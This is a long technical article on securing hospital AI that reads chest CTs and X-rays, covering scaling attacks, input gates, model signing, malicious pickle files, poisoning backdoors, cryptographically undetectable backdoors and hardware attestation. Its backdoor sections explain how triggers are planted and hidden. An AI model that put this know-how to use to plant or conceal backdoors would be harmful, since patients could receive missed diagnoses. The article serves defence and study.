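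Mayer and colleagues relate their result to adversarial examples because in both cases a change that people can't see may alter a model's answer. The comparison is limited because an attacker searches for the most damaging change, whereas compression isn't aimed at the model, which is probably why it so rarely mattered.

The study also found that, before any conversion, the open-source program that supplied images to the models left faint seams where neighbouring pictures of the slide met. The manufacturer's viewer left no seams, so a pathologist using it would have seen a slightly different image from the one the model analysed.

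Lossless compression would avoid the second loss, but Mayer and colleagues estimate that it would make the DICOM files three to four times larger. If the images are recompressed with loss, they advise re-evaluating the model before using it on them. A hospital that stores its chest CTs with lossy compression could do this by running the nodule model on compressed and uncompressed copies of the same scans.

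### When shrinking an image changes its content

Many models need a smaller image than the scanner produces. Software can quickly shrink an image to a fifth of its width and height by keeping one pixel from each block of 25. Someone who knows which pixels the software keeps can alter only those. Because they make up 4% of the image, a person viewing it at full size may notice nothing, but the model receives only the altered pixels.

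Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023) explain in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* that these attacks don't depend on the model, because the manipulation happens before the model receives the image. Even a model that perfectly resists adversarial examples would give the wrong answer.

The best defence is to shrink images with a method that uses every pixel. Area scaling averages each block of pixels, so an attacker would have to change most of the block, which would make the change visible. *SliceWorld* shrinks its CT slices this way. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) reports that antialiasing, which smooths the image while shrinking it, eliminated the threat in its tests and reduced performance by only a couple of percent. *Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2017) also suggests rejecting images that aren't already the right size, but a hospital can't easily do that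 when its scanners produce images of different sizes.

Software can also look for signs of the manipulation. Quiring and colleagues detected 99% to 100% of cases in which the attacker had replaced the whole picture. When only a small area changed, as it would for a nodule, looking for regular patterns in the image caught 90% of cases, and comparing neighbouring pixels caught at least 75%. Attackers who knew about the pattern search could evade it, but the pixel comparison still worked. Area scaling stops the manipulation even if nobody detects it, so a hospital should first ask its supplier which scaling method the software uses.

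The risk for the chest CT is fairly small. Its pixels are typically about 0.7 mm wide, so resampling to 1 mm with ordinary interpolation ignores few or none of them. The risk is greater for X-rays, because they can be thousands of pixels wide and models often shrink them to a few hundred.

### The input gate

An input gate is software that checks each scan before inference and sends doubtful ones to a person. For the chest CT, it could work in this order:

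1. Decode every slice, check that the required metadata is present and verify any signature. According to Nikolov and colleagues, 0.1% to 0.5% of the files in even a well-maintained archive are usually unreadable.
2. Check that all slices carry the same patient and study identifiers, and that these match the hospital's order for the scan.
3. Compare the modality (CT, MRI and so on), body part and acquisition protocol with the range in which someone has validated the model. The protocol includes slice thickness, contrast dye and the reconstruction kernel, a filter that makes the image sharper or smoother. For an X-ray, the gate also checks the view.
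4. Look for missing or blank slices, blur from movement, heavy noise and implausible densities.
5. Score how far the scan differs from those the model is meant to handle. If it differs too much, treat it as an out-of-distribution input.

The third step can't rely on metadata alone. Nikolov and colleagues warn that the body part label may be missing or inconsistent and that X-ray files often give the wrong view or side. A small model that recognises body parts from the pixels would be a useful second check.

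The limits on which scans a model accepts should come from validation, not simply from the training data. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan trained their tumour model on contrast-enhanced scans from Siemens machines, but it was similarly accurate on scans from other manufacturers' machines and on scans without contrast. An input check that rejected such scans would needlessly withhold the model from patients.

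The density check has to run after the conversion to HU and before clipping. If the software applied the intercept twice, the lung would be at −1,874 HU, which is impossible. After clipping and normalisation, every value lies between 0 and 1, so a range check would not detect the error.

A plausible range is harder to define. Nikolov and colleagues give −1,000 to 3,000 HU as an example, but NEMA notes that values can fall below −1,000 HU in low-dose lung scans and below −4,000 HU with sharp kernels, and that titanium can reach 15,000 HU. A gate that rejected every scan with a value outside the example range would reject many good ones. It would do better to check typical values, such as whether the air around the patient averages close to −1,000 HU.

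### Scoring unfamiliar scans

A common way to do the fifth step uses features, the numbers a model computes internally from an image. If *z* is the list of features for a new scan, its squared Mahalanobis distance from the familiar scans is

*D*² = (*z* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − *μ*)

Here *μ* is the average for familiar scans, and the matrix Σ describes how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. Suppose two unrelated features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. A scan that is 2 above average on only the first feature scores (2/2)² = 1, while one that is 2 above average on only the second scores (2/0.5)² = 16. The gate flags scans whose score exceeds a threshold.

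Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan compared this distance with several other methods, including the energy score, which uses the strength of the model's raw outputs, and their own detector, RF-Deep. RF-Deep takes features from around each suspected tumour and passes them to a random forest, a large set of decision trees whose predictions are averaged. Unlike the other two methods, RF-Deep learns from examples of unsuitable scans, and 20 suitable and 20 unsuitable scans were enough for good results.

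The table shows the share of unsuitable scans that each method let through when its threshold accepted 95% of lung-cancer scans. The false-alarm rate was therefore 5% throughout. (The paper calls the figures below "false positives", but for a hospital they are misses.)

| Unsuitable scans | Mahalanobis distance | Energy score | RF-Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney cancer | 3.1% | 17.5% | 0.0% |
| Healthy pancreas | 2.8% | 30.0% | 0.0% |
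| Blood clot in the lung | 45.1% | 39.9% | 19.9% |
| Chest CT, no COVID-19 or cancer | 58.5% | 43.0% | 32.7% |
| Chest CT with COVID-19 | 95.9% | 32.6% | 25.9% |

The RF-Deep figures are for the version meant for hospitals that don't know what kind of unsuitable scan to expect. That version was trained on examples of every group except COVID-19.

A scan of the wrong body part, which might arrive through a routing error, is evidently easy to detect with either RF-Deep or the Mahalanobis distance. Chest scans showing a different disease are much harder to detect, and even RF-Deep misses between a fifth and a third of them.

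A false-alarm rate of 5% is more tolerable here than in forgery detection. Out of 10,000 suitable chest CTs, the gate would hold back about 500, but a radiologist would have read those anyway and would only lose the model's help.

RF-Deep's results are worse for small nodules. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan separately analysed scans in which the model had marked at most 4.32 cubic centimetres as tumour, the volume of a ball about 20 mm across. In this group, RF-Deep misclassified 69% of the scans with blood clots and 54% of those without COVID-19 or cancer. A small nodule like the one in the follow-up CT would be well below that size.

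RF-Deep also has nothing to examine if the model marks no tumour. The researchers suggest flagging every such scan. This caused few false alarms in their data because the model marked a tumour in nearly all the suitable scans. In a hospital that screens people for nodules, many suitable scans contain none, so this rule would flag many healthy patients.

### What passes the gate

A scan forged with CT-GAN would probably pass every step unless the scanner had digitally signed the slices. Its identifiers, protocol and densities would look normal, and the forged nodule resembles those in the model's training data, so there is no reason to expect a high score on a test for unfamiliar scans. A suitable scan of the wrong patient would also pass the gate after a mix-up at the worklist.

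A gate that checks one scan at a time can also miss a gradual change in the kind of patients the hospital sees. If the gate uses its own conversion software, it may pass a correct array while the model receives a faulty one, so the final checks should run on the same array that goes to the model.

### Making the conversion repeatable

To find out later what the model received, a hospital must be able to repeat the conversion exactly. *Best Practices and Scoring System on Reviewing A.I. based Medical Imaging Papers* (2022) recommends that researchers describe every step that changes pixel values before the image reaches the model. Its CT example gives the window, the scaling and the final size of 224 × 224 pixels, but not the resizing method, which determines whether hidden pixels could dominate the shrunken image. Written descriptions leave gaps like this, so the supplier should also number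 each version of the conversion code and keep the old versions.

The supplier can then prepare a set of reference scans and publish the hash of the array that each should produce. The hospital runs these scans through the software at installation and after every update. If a hash differs, something in the conversion has changed. The set should include awkward cases, such as a file with an intercept of −8,192, slices that arrive out of order and a scan with filler values.

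A hash mismatch is sometimes harmless. Two processors, or two versions of a software library, can round the last digit of a calculation differently, which changes the hash completely. The supplier can reduce the problem by keeping the library versions the same and rounding the values before hashing, though a value near the boundary between two roundings can still round differently. When hashes don't match, comparing the arrays number by number will show whether the difference is only rounding or a real change to the image, such as a missing nodule.

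For each patient, the hospital should log the hashes of the original files, the version of the conversion code and the hash of the final array. The array's hash should also cover its dimensions, axis order and spacing, because the same numbers in a different arrangement make a different image. If someone later disputes the diagnosis, an investigator can verify the scanner's signature on the stored files, run the same version of the code and compare the resulting hash with the logged one. A match would link the signed scan to the logged hash, as long as nobody had altered the log. If the software had applied the intercept twice, the investigator would reproduce the faulty array and could see that the nodule was missing.

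## Checking the model file, its suppliers and its training data

Even if the correct array reaches the inference server, the diagnosis depends on the software that processes it. To check whether the server holds the approved nodule model, a hospital must first decide what counts as the model. It can then check fairly easily that no part has changed since the supplier released it. Detecting a backdoor planted before the release is much harder, and in some cases may be impossible.

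### What has to stay fixed

People often use "model" to mean the weights, the numbers that the supplier adjusted during training. Two servers with identical weights can give different diagnoses for the same image, because the result also depends on code and settings.

| Part | A change that leaves the weights intact | Possible effect on the chest CT |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture (the code that applies the weights) | An update leaves out a processing step | Scores become unreliable |
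| Conversion code | A soft-tissue window replaces the lung window | A ground-glass nodule disappears |
| Decision threshold | Someone raises it from 0.5 to 0.7 | Fewer nodules reach the report |
| Configuration | Someone swaps the labels "benign" and "malignant" | A dangerous nodule looks harmless |
| Software libraries | A new version resamples images differently | Small nodules get different scores |

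The threshold is probably the easiest of these to change. The model scores each candidate nodule, and the software reports those that score above the threshold. Suppose the model finds three candidates in the follow-up CT, with scores of 0.91, 0.62 and 0.35, and the patient's nodule is the one at 0.62. With a threshold of 0.5, the software reports it. If someone raises the threshold to 0.7, the software no longer reports it, although the scores are the same and the hash of the weights file still matches. A threshold of 0.3 would add the third candidate, which may well be a false alarm. The accuracy the supplier measured during validation applies only to the threshold it used then.

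Suppliers may store a model's weights with fewer digits (quantisation) to make it faster. This completely changes the file's hash, even if the model gives almost the same answers. If the server quantises the weights after checking the signature, the signature covers a file that the server doesn't run. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026), which is about language models, calls this a "verifiability gap". A supplier can avoid it by validating and signing the quantised version.

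### Signing the whole release

Model signing applies the digital signatures described earlier for CT slices to a folder of model files. Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer developed a tool for this with the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announced version 1.0, and Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, described the signature format. Sigstore is a set of services that lets developers sign software without looking after a private key for years. For the nodule model, signing would work like this:

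1. The supplier's software lists every file in the release, including the weights, code and settings, and computes a hash of each. This list is the manifest.
2. The supplier's training system, or an employee, logs in through an identity provider. Sigstore's certificate authority then issues a certificate that links this identity to a signing key. The certificate expires after just enough time to sign one model.
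3. The software signs the manifest, so one signature covers all the files.
4. Sigstore records the signature and certificate in a transparency log, a public record of signing events, and returns proof that the log contains the entry.
5. The hospital's software checks the signature, the certificate and the proof. It also confirms that the identity in the certificate is the supplier's, since anyone can sign a model under their own name.
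6. The software hashes the files it received and compares them with the manifest. The server loads the model only if everything matches.

The proof from the log lets the hospital verify the signature long after the certificate has expired. If somebody monitors the log, the supplier can also find out when an employee has secretly signed an altered model in the company's name. A supplier that doesn't want a public record can use a private Sigstore installation or ordinary certificates, but outsiders are then less likely to notice misuse.

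Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates the check on a small language model from IBM. The signed model passes verification at first, but deleting one configuration file makes verification fail, even though the weights are intact.

Signing each file separately would be weaker because, as Red Hat points out, users could then combine files that the supplier never meant to go together. For example, an attacker could pair this year's nodule model with last year's threshold, and both signatures would be valid. Signing only the weights is worse because it leaves the other files unprotected. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that works through templates and metadata files outside the signature. Signing the entire release and verifying it at inference time prevents this attack, but according to the paper, open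 model hubs, where developers share models, rarely do so.

If the supplier stores the threshold in a signed file, a hospital that adjusts it for its own patients would invalidate the supplier's signature. The supplier could keep the threshold in a separate file, which the hospital would then sign itself.

An old release keeps its valid signature, so if someone replaces the current nodule model with a complete copy of last year's, every check in the list above still succeeds. The hospital therefore needs its own record of the manifest it approved, and the server should refuse any other. Running the verification program independently of the supplier's installer also helps, because someone who can replace the whole package can replace a checker inside it. Even then, the check only covers the files before loading. Proving what is running afterwards requires evidence from the hardware.

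### Model files that run code

The signature check has to come before loading because opening some model files can give an attacker control of the server. Many developers save models with pickle, Python's built-in way of storing objects. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) explains that a pickle file is a sequence of instructions for rebuilding the object, and an attacker who controls those instructions can make the computer run any code. A malicious file could change the threshold, copy patient data or attack the PACS before the model analyses any scans.

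*Beyond F1* (2026) notes that Python's documentation warns against opening untrusted pickle files and that PyTorch, a widely used AI toolkit, offers a restricted loading mode. Developers still use the format, and a study cited in *PickleFuzzer* found that monthly downloads of pickle-based model repositories from Hugging Face, the largest model hub, rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion in the two years to March 2025.

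Hugging Face scans uploaded files for malicious code, and *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) found that it also uses two outside scanning services. But PyTorch can load a model directly from any public code repository, which bypasses Hugging Face. *DITTO* (2026) says that existing scanners skip some files and give inaccurate results. In the researchers' tests, the paper's own scanner caught every malicious file and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the safe ones, but a new attack written to evade it might still get through.

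Formats such as Safetensors protect the server from malicious code in the weights file because they store arrays of numbers and no instructions to run. A hospital should ask for the weights in such a format, but the format does not prevent a backdoor, which is encoded in the numbers themselves.

### Bills of materials and build attestations

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a program. If researchers find a flaw in a library that decodes compressed DICOM images, the hospital can search its SBOMs to see whether the nodule software uses that library. SPDX and CycloneDX are the most widely adopted formats, but *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) argues that existing standards leave out some things that matter in an AI system.

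An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) extends a software bill of materials to cover the model, its training data and its origins. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) distinguishes it from a model card, which mainly describes a model's behaviour and intended use for human readers. The format in *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) includes a hash of the model file and settings such as quantisation and processor type. For diagnosis, the supplier should add the decision threshold and the version of the conversion code.

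A bill of materials lists a model's components, and a build attestation is a signed statement of how the supplier combined them. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose recording the versions of the datasets, training code and software environment, along with the random seeds, and tying this record to the hash of the finished model. A program they call a promotion gate would check the evidence before anyone used the model, then allow, quarantine or block it. The gate would quarantine a pickle file from an unknown signer. Tan and colleagues haven't tested the gate, and they accept that many models will arrive without trustworthy records.

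If the supplier signs its own attestation, the hospital also depends on the supplier's honesty. A dataset hash can later show that someone replaced the training scans, but not that the nodule labels were originally correct.

Little is publicly known about how often medical AI suppliers use these methods. Outside medicine, *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* gives the example of NVIDIA, which signs all the models it publishes in its own NGC catalogue. In the United States, manufacturers of connected medical devices must already give the regulator an SBOM, but a conventional SBOM doesn't have to identify the weights or the training data. The Health Sector Coordinating Council, whose cybersecurity group has more than 400 member organisations, published guidance in November 2025 that names model poisoning as a threat to AI-enabled medical devices. That shows the sector is worried, but not how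 many devices check a signature before loading a model.

### How poisoned data creates a backdoor

Google says that signing lets every user trust a model, "assuming the training infrastructure is trustworthy and not compromised". This is a large assumption, because a model with a backdoor can still have a valid signature. The supplier may sign it unknowingly after an attacker alters the training data, or a dishonest supplier may sign it deliberately.

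In data poisoning, the attacker changes some of the examples from which the model learns. To plant a backdoor in a nodule detector, someone might add a faint pattern to a few hundred training scans and delete the nodule markings from them. The model learns to find nodules in ordinary scans and to ignore them when the pattern is present. Training minimises the total error on both groups:

error on clean scans with correct labels + error on triggered scans with the attacker's labels

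The model can usually do well on both, so an accuracy test on ordinary scans gives no warning.

In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, Tamang (2026) measured this on 4,708 small chest X-rays labelled as normal or pneumonia. The trigger was a white square of 3 × 3 pixels near one corner, and the poisoned images were labelled normal. Tamang trained five models at each poisoning rate and tested them on new X-rays. In the table, trigger success is the share of pneumonia X-rays that the model classified as normal when the square was present.

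| Poisoned share | Poisoned images (approx.) | Accuracy without the trigger | Trigger success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 86.6% | 2.9% |
| 1% | 47 | 86.9% | 98.9% |
| 5% | 235 | 86.2% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 471 | 75.6% | 100.0% |

With about 47 poisoned images, the square made the models miss pneumonia almost every time, and accuracy on images without the square did not fall. With 10% of the images poisoned, average accuracy dropped and varied widely between the five models. A careful supplier might notice this, so an attacker does better by poisoning fewer images.

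*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* argues that the number of poisoned images matters more than their share of the training set, and that an attacker needs roughly 200 to 400 whether the set has 10,000 images or a million. Tamang's result suggests that fewer than 200 may be enough. However, Tamang's images were only 28 pixels wide and the white square was easy to learn, so the experiment can't show how many scans an attacker would need to poison for a 3D nodule detector.

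### Backdoors in medical foundation models

Developers train a foundation model on a very large general dataset, then adapt it to particular tasks. *BAPLe++* (Khan, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) studied four medical foundation models trained on images paired with text. To classify an X-ray, such a model converts the image and a description of each possible disease into lists of numbers, then picks the disease whose list is most similar to the image's.

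Developers can use prompt learning to adapt the model without changing its weights. They train a short list of numbers, called the prompt, which goes in front of each disease name. This takes few labelled images, which appeals to hospitals, but it also gives an attacker a small file to corrupt. The new study builds on an earlier attack, BAPLe, in which the attacker trained the prompt together with faint noise to add to the images. BAPLe succeeded more than 90% of the time across several models and datasets, with little loss of accuracy on clean images.

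This attack does not change the foundation model's weights, so their hash and signature remain valid. A hospital would find the altered prompt only if the signed manifest included the prompt and the attacker changed it after signing. Khan and colleagues describe two ways a hospital could receive such a prompt. A dishonest company could train it on the hospital's clean data, or an attacker could publish it on a model hub.

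The team also copied corrupted prompts and their noise from one foundation model to another. The backdoor sometimes still worked, depending on the dataset and on which model the prompts were copied from. Switching to another foundation model while keeping the prompt therefore does not reliably remove the backdoor. The experiments covered chest X-rays and tissue slides, not CT.

### Looking for a backdoor

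The largest public effort to detect backdoors was TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2020. According to Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, the most successful approach was arguably to reconstruct the trigger, especially as models grew larger. The investigator searches for a small pattern that pushes many different clean images to the same answer. For a pattern *p*, a mask *m* that says where to put it, and a target answer *t*, the search minimises

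average error of *f*((1 − *m*)·*x* + *m*·*p*) against *t* + *λ* × size of *m*

Here *f* is the model, *x* is a clean image, and *λ* sets how strongly the search is weighted toward small patterns. If a patch covering 1% of an X-ray changes every pneumonia result to normal, the model is suspect. This version of the search assumes that the trigger is small and stays in one place. A faint change across a whole CT volume would be much harder to find, and the search already takes a lot of computing.

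Finding a trigger doesn't prove that anyone planted it. TrojAI's researchers found that models also pick up "natural trojans", such as linking cows with grass because most cow photographs contain grass. A nodule model might similarly learn to link a certain label on the image with healthy lungs. The origin hardly matters to the patient, since anyone who discovers the shortcut could exploit it.

TrojAI's other main approach is to check the weights for statistical anomalies without running the model. This is fast, but it works best on small models and when the investigator has a reference set of models. A hospital with one commercial nodule detector is unlikely to have such a set. Reese and colleagues also report that a trojan detector developed for one kind of AI often fails on another.

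An investigator with access to the training data can look for unusual activations, the numbers the model computes internally for each image. Tamang tested two such methods. The spectral method finds the direction in which the activations of a class vary most and ranks images by how far their activations lie from the class average in that direction. The clustering method divides each class into two groups and flags the smaller group if it contains at most 35% of the class. Without that limit, the method would flag part of every clean class, because it always makes two groups.

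Tamang ran both on the X-rays and on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small everyday photographs. (As before, an AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.)

| Training images | Poisoned share | Spectral AUROC | Caught by clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 1% | 0.986 | 99.6% |
| Chest X-rays | 5% | 0.940 | 99.8% |
| Chest X-rays | 10% | 0.894 | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 0.934 | 91.6% |
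| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 0.811 | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 0.545 | 0.0% |

In the last row, both detectors failed on a backdoor that worked 97.2% of the time, probably because half of the target class was poisoned. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of 5,000 training images each, and poisoning 10% of all the training images added another 5,000 to the target class. Neither half was then small enough for the clustering method to flag, and the poisoned images were probably no longer unusual enough for the spectral method. Combining the two scores didn't help because both detectors had failed. An attacker who knows the 35% limit can aim to exceed it, but someone might notice so many wrong labels.

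The X-ray results are encouraging, but they come from one preprint that used tiny images and an obvious trigger. A hospital usually can't repeat the test on its own nodule model because the supplier keeps the training scans. The supplier or an independent auditor would have to run it.

Another option is to run two independently trained nodule models on the same scan and send disagreements to a radiologist. This works only if the models don't share a backdoor. Even products from different companies may share one if they used the same public dataset or started from the same foundation model. Models that haven't been tampered with also often disagree about small nodules, so most disagreements would not be caused by tampering.

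### Removing a backdoor

A supplier can also try to remove a backdoor without looking for its trigger, by pruning the parts of the model that clean images hardly use and retraining the rest on trusted data. This assumes that the backdoor relies on those parts and that retraining disturbs it. Reese and colleagues conclude that removing a backdoor completely without harming normal performance is still an unsolved problem. Some of the backdoor may survive, and the supplier has no sure way to tell whether it has.

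For corrupted prompts, Khan and colleagues propose DePLe, which trains a new prompt on a small set of clean images. The training rewards correct answers and distance from the suspect prompt. DePLe reduced the backdoor's success more consistently than blurring, compressing or otherwise filtering the input images, and it mostly preserved accuracy on clean images. The method needs trusted, labelled images, and a hospital that has them could also consider discarding the suspect prompt and training a new one from scratch.

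### Backdoors that nobody can detect

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard assumptions in cryptography, no efficient method can find every backdoor. They define a backdoor as undetectable if no program that runs in a reasonable time can tell a model with the backdoor from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. The person who planted the backdoor keeps a secret key, which lets them change the model's answer by slightly altering any input.

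Their first construction works for any model but assumes that the investigator can only submit inputs and see the answers. The malicious supplier adds a signature check to the nodule model. For almost every scan the check fails and the model behaves normally. An attacker with the private key can compute a signature of the scan and hide it in the least significant bits of some pixels. The check then passes and the model gives whatever answer the attacker wants. Testing more scans doesn't help, because nobody without the key can find even one scan on which the altered model differs from the original. Finding one would require forging a digital signature. However, someone who can inspect the model may notice the signature check, because this construction doesn't hide it.

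The second construction withstands an investigator who sees all the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple network with one hidden layer, which computes

*h*(*x*) = sign of Σ *wᵢ* cos(2π(*gᵢ*·*x* + *bᵢ*))

An honest supplier chooses the numbers *gᵢ* at random and then trains only the weights *wᵢ*, but a dishonest one can pick *gᵢ* that look random and have a hidden relation to a secret key. Adding the key to the input shifts each cosine by about half a turn, which reverses its sign. For example, two terms of 0.8 and −0.3 add up to 0.5, and a positive sum might mean "cancer". Adding the key changes the terms to about −0.8 and 0.3, so the sum becomes about −0.5 and the answer changes to "no cancer".

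A program that could distinguish these *gᵢ* from truly random numbers would also solve a lattice problem on which cryptographers base encryption meant to resist quantum computers. The proof therefore holds only if that problem is as hard as cryptographers believe. The supplier can run the prescribed training program on the prescribed data and tamper only with the random numbers. But the same key works on every input, so anyone who obtains a triggered scan and its original can subtract one from the other and copy the trigger.

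### What the proof leaves open

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted party must assume the risk of a backdoor. This is sound advice, but their stronger proof does not cover a typical nodule detector. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that this proof applies only to single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. A nodule detector has many layers, and training changes all of them.

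Later work has narrowed this gap. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) claims a method for planting provably undetectable backdoors in pre-trained image classifiers. Another construction works on arbitrary networks with a cryptographic method for disguising programs, but *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes such constructions as far from practical. A hospital shouldn't assume a model is safe just because it is deep.

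*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that a defender can recover a backdoor that comes only from wrongly labelled data. If a model can learn the trigger rule from labelled examples, the defender can learn it from the same number of examples by repeating the training. In experiments on four language models, the defender could recover every backdoor that worked. This result applies to an outsider who poisons a supplier's dataset, but not to a supplier who writes the backdoor directly into the weights or tampers with the random numbers. The defender also needs examples of triggered inputs, so the method does not help a hospital that has never knowingly seen one.

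It might be possible to neutralise a backdoor without finding it. Extra training may not work, because Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a malicious supplier can rebuild any network so that it gives the same answers but isn't changed by further training with the usual method. They also analysed adding random noise to the input and averaging the model's answers. This helps if the noise is much larger than the trigger, but too much noise would also hide a small nodule.

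In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024), some of the same researchers are more pessimistic about noise, because a malicious supplier can corrupt the answers for every input close to a chosen one. They propose asking the model about random inputs far from the original and combining the answers. Suppose a faulty program adds numbers correctly most of the time. To compute *x* + *y*, the user picks a random *u* and asks the program for *x* + *u*, for *y* − *u*, and then for the sum of the two results. The *u* cancels out, so corrupting only the program's answer for *x* + *y* has no effect. Repeating this with different values of *u* and taking the majority answer makes an error very unlikely. The method works only if the correct answers follow a suitable mathematical pattern, such as a nearly linear function. Nobody has shown that lung nodule diagnoses follow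 one, and there is no obvious way to split a chest CT into random scans whose diagnoses add up to the right one.

Verified training is more realistic for high-risk models. An independent party would choose the random numbers and check that the supplier had used them with the agreed code and data. The random seeds in Tan and colleagues' attestations are of limited use here if the supplier picks them. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that proving a training run takes the supplier considerably more work than the training alone. Verified training also makes most sense when the supplier only provides computing power, but a hospital normally buys a nodule model for the supplier's expertise.

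For now, the hospital's best protection may be to make triggers hard to insert, because an attacker can use a backdoor on the follow-up CT only if the scan contains the trigger. If the scanner signs each slice and the AI server verifies the signatures, the server will detect any pattern added in the PACS or on the network. A trigger could still enter through the conversion software or occur naturally, like the scanner tag or noise pattern in Cuocolo's example. Tests with known answers would reveal such a trigger only if a test scan happened to contain it. A radiologist who reads the original scan before looking at the AI result may still see the nodule, because the backdoor affects only the model.

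## Proving which model ran on which image

Checking the signature on a model before loading it doesn't show what the server does afterwards. This matters most when the hospital sends the chest CT to a supplier's cloud service, because the hospital can't see which model produced the list of nodules it gets back. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) warns that customers would find it hard to detect if a provider used a smaller or more heavily quantised model than advertised.

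The hospital could ask for a statement signed by the server's processor, ask for a mathematical proof, or have someone repeat the calculation.

### Remote attestation step by step

A trusted execution environment is a hardware-isolated area of a processor that protects running code and data from the rest of the machine. On servers, it usually holds a whole virtual machine, which is a computer simulated in software. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP both work this way. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory, so the cloud company's administrators can't use the host software to read it.

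Remote attestation gives the hospital a hardware-signed statement of which software is running there. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution*, describe how this works on TDX. For the follow-up CT, the steps would be:

1. When the cloud server creates the virtual machine, a trusted part of the processor hashes its components. As further software and the model files load, the virtual machine adds their hashes to a special register.
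2. The hospital sends the scan with a challenge, a random number it has never used before.
3. The model analyses the scan, and the software around it hashes the input and the output.
4. The software passes the processor a short value computed from the challenge and these hashes. The processor puts this value in a report together with the start-up measurements, and a protected Intel program signs the result, known as a quote.
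5. The hospital checks the signature against Intel's certificates and compares the measurements with reference values for the approved release.

Each new entry in the register also covers the previous ones, as in a hash-chained log. Software can add to the register but can't set it to a value of its choice, so a malicious program that loads later can't erase the evidence that it loaded. To interpret a measurement, the hospital needs reference values from a source it trusts. Without them, it could only confirm that the signature on the measurement is genuine.

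### Linking the statement to this CT

Without the input and output hashes, a genuine quote shows only that the approved software was running on a protected machine. A dishonest operator could keep one such machine to answer challenges and send the actual scans to a cheaper model elsewhere. The software therefore has to compute something like

value = hash of [challenge, input hash, model hash, output hash]

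and have the processor include it in the report. The hospital then computes the same value from its own challenge, the files it sent, the approved model's hash and the result it received. If the service also sends the four parts separately, the hospital can see which one is wrong.

| What happened | Part that doesn't match |
|---|---|
| The operator reused yesterday's quote | Challenge |
| The model analysed another patient's scan | Input hash |
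| The server loaded last year's weights | Model hash |
| Someone changed 4 mm to 14 mm on the way back | Output hash |

If the service converts the DICOM files itself, the protected software should hash both the files it received and the final array. The conversion code must also be part of the measured software, because a wrong density window could hide the nodule even if the input hash matched.

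The hashes come from software inside the virtual machine, so they are only as reliable as that software is while it runs. Chantasantitam and colleagues point out that widely used AI libraries such as PyTorch have had security flaws. An attacker who exploited one could replace the weights after start-up without changing the measurements.

EVOLVE rewrites the AI program so that a small monitor checks nearly every write to memory. A flag starts at 1 and drops to 0 if code outside the requested operation tries to write to the output. The quote covers this flag along with the input and output. On average, requests took 1.07 times as long with EVOLVE for decision trees and 2.13 times as long for a simple kind of neural network. Both are much simpler than a 3D nodule detector, so the slowdown for a real diagnostic model is unknown.

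### Graphics processors and the cost of protection

Nodule detectors normally run on a graphics processor (GPU), so the protected area has to include the GPU. NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs have a confidential computing mode for this. The main processor supplies its quote, the GPU supplies an attestation report, and the two encrypt the data they exchange. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the H100 generation doesn't encrypt GPU memory or the direct links between GPUs, but the next generation encrypts both.

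Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran language models on the same server with confidential computing on and off. With good settings, turning it on reduced the number of requests the server could handle by about 1% to 3%. With standard software, the reduction was 30% to 40%, which they attribute to avoidable settings. Calculations inside the GPU ran at practically normal speed. The slowdown came from communication, because encrypted data reached the GPU at only about 10 gigabytes per second and each command took at least 12 microseconds longer.

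These figures suggest a CT model would lose very little time. A scan of 157 million voxels at four bytes each is about 628 megabytes, which would take 0.06 seconds to transfer. If the model needed 10,000 GPU commands, they would add another 0.12 seconds. But nobody seems to have measured the delay for a medical imaging model. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in the technology, and they did not measure how long the protected machine took to start or produce its attestation.

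There also seems to be no published account of a hospital using attestation to check an AI diagnosis from images. The closest health example may be *Secure phasing of private genomes in a trusted execution environment with TX-Phase*, which describes a service that analyses genomes in a protected area of an Intel processor and lets users check the attestation before they upload anything. *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models*, a review of medical language models, explains that trusted execution environments are used to keep patient data secret from cloud administrators. The same hardware can also serve a different purpose, proving which model ran.

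### What the 2025 memory attacks changed

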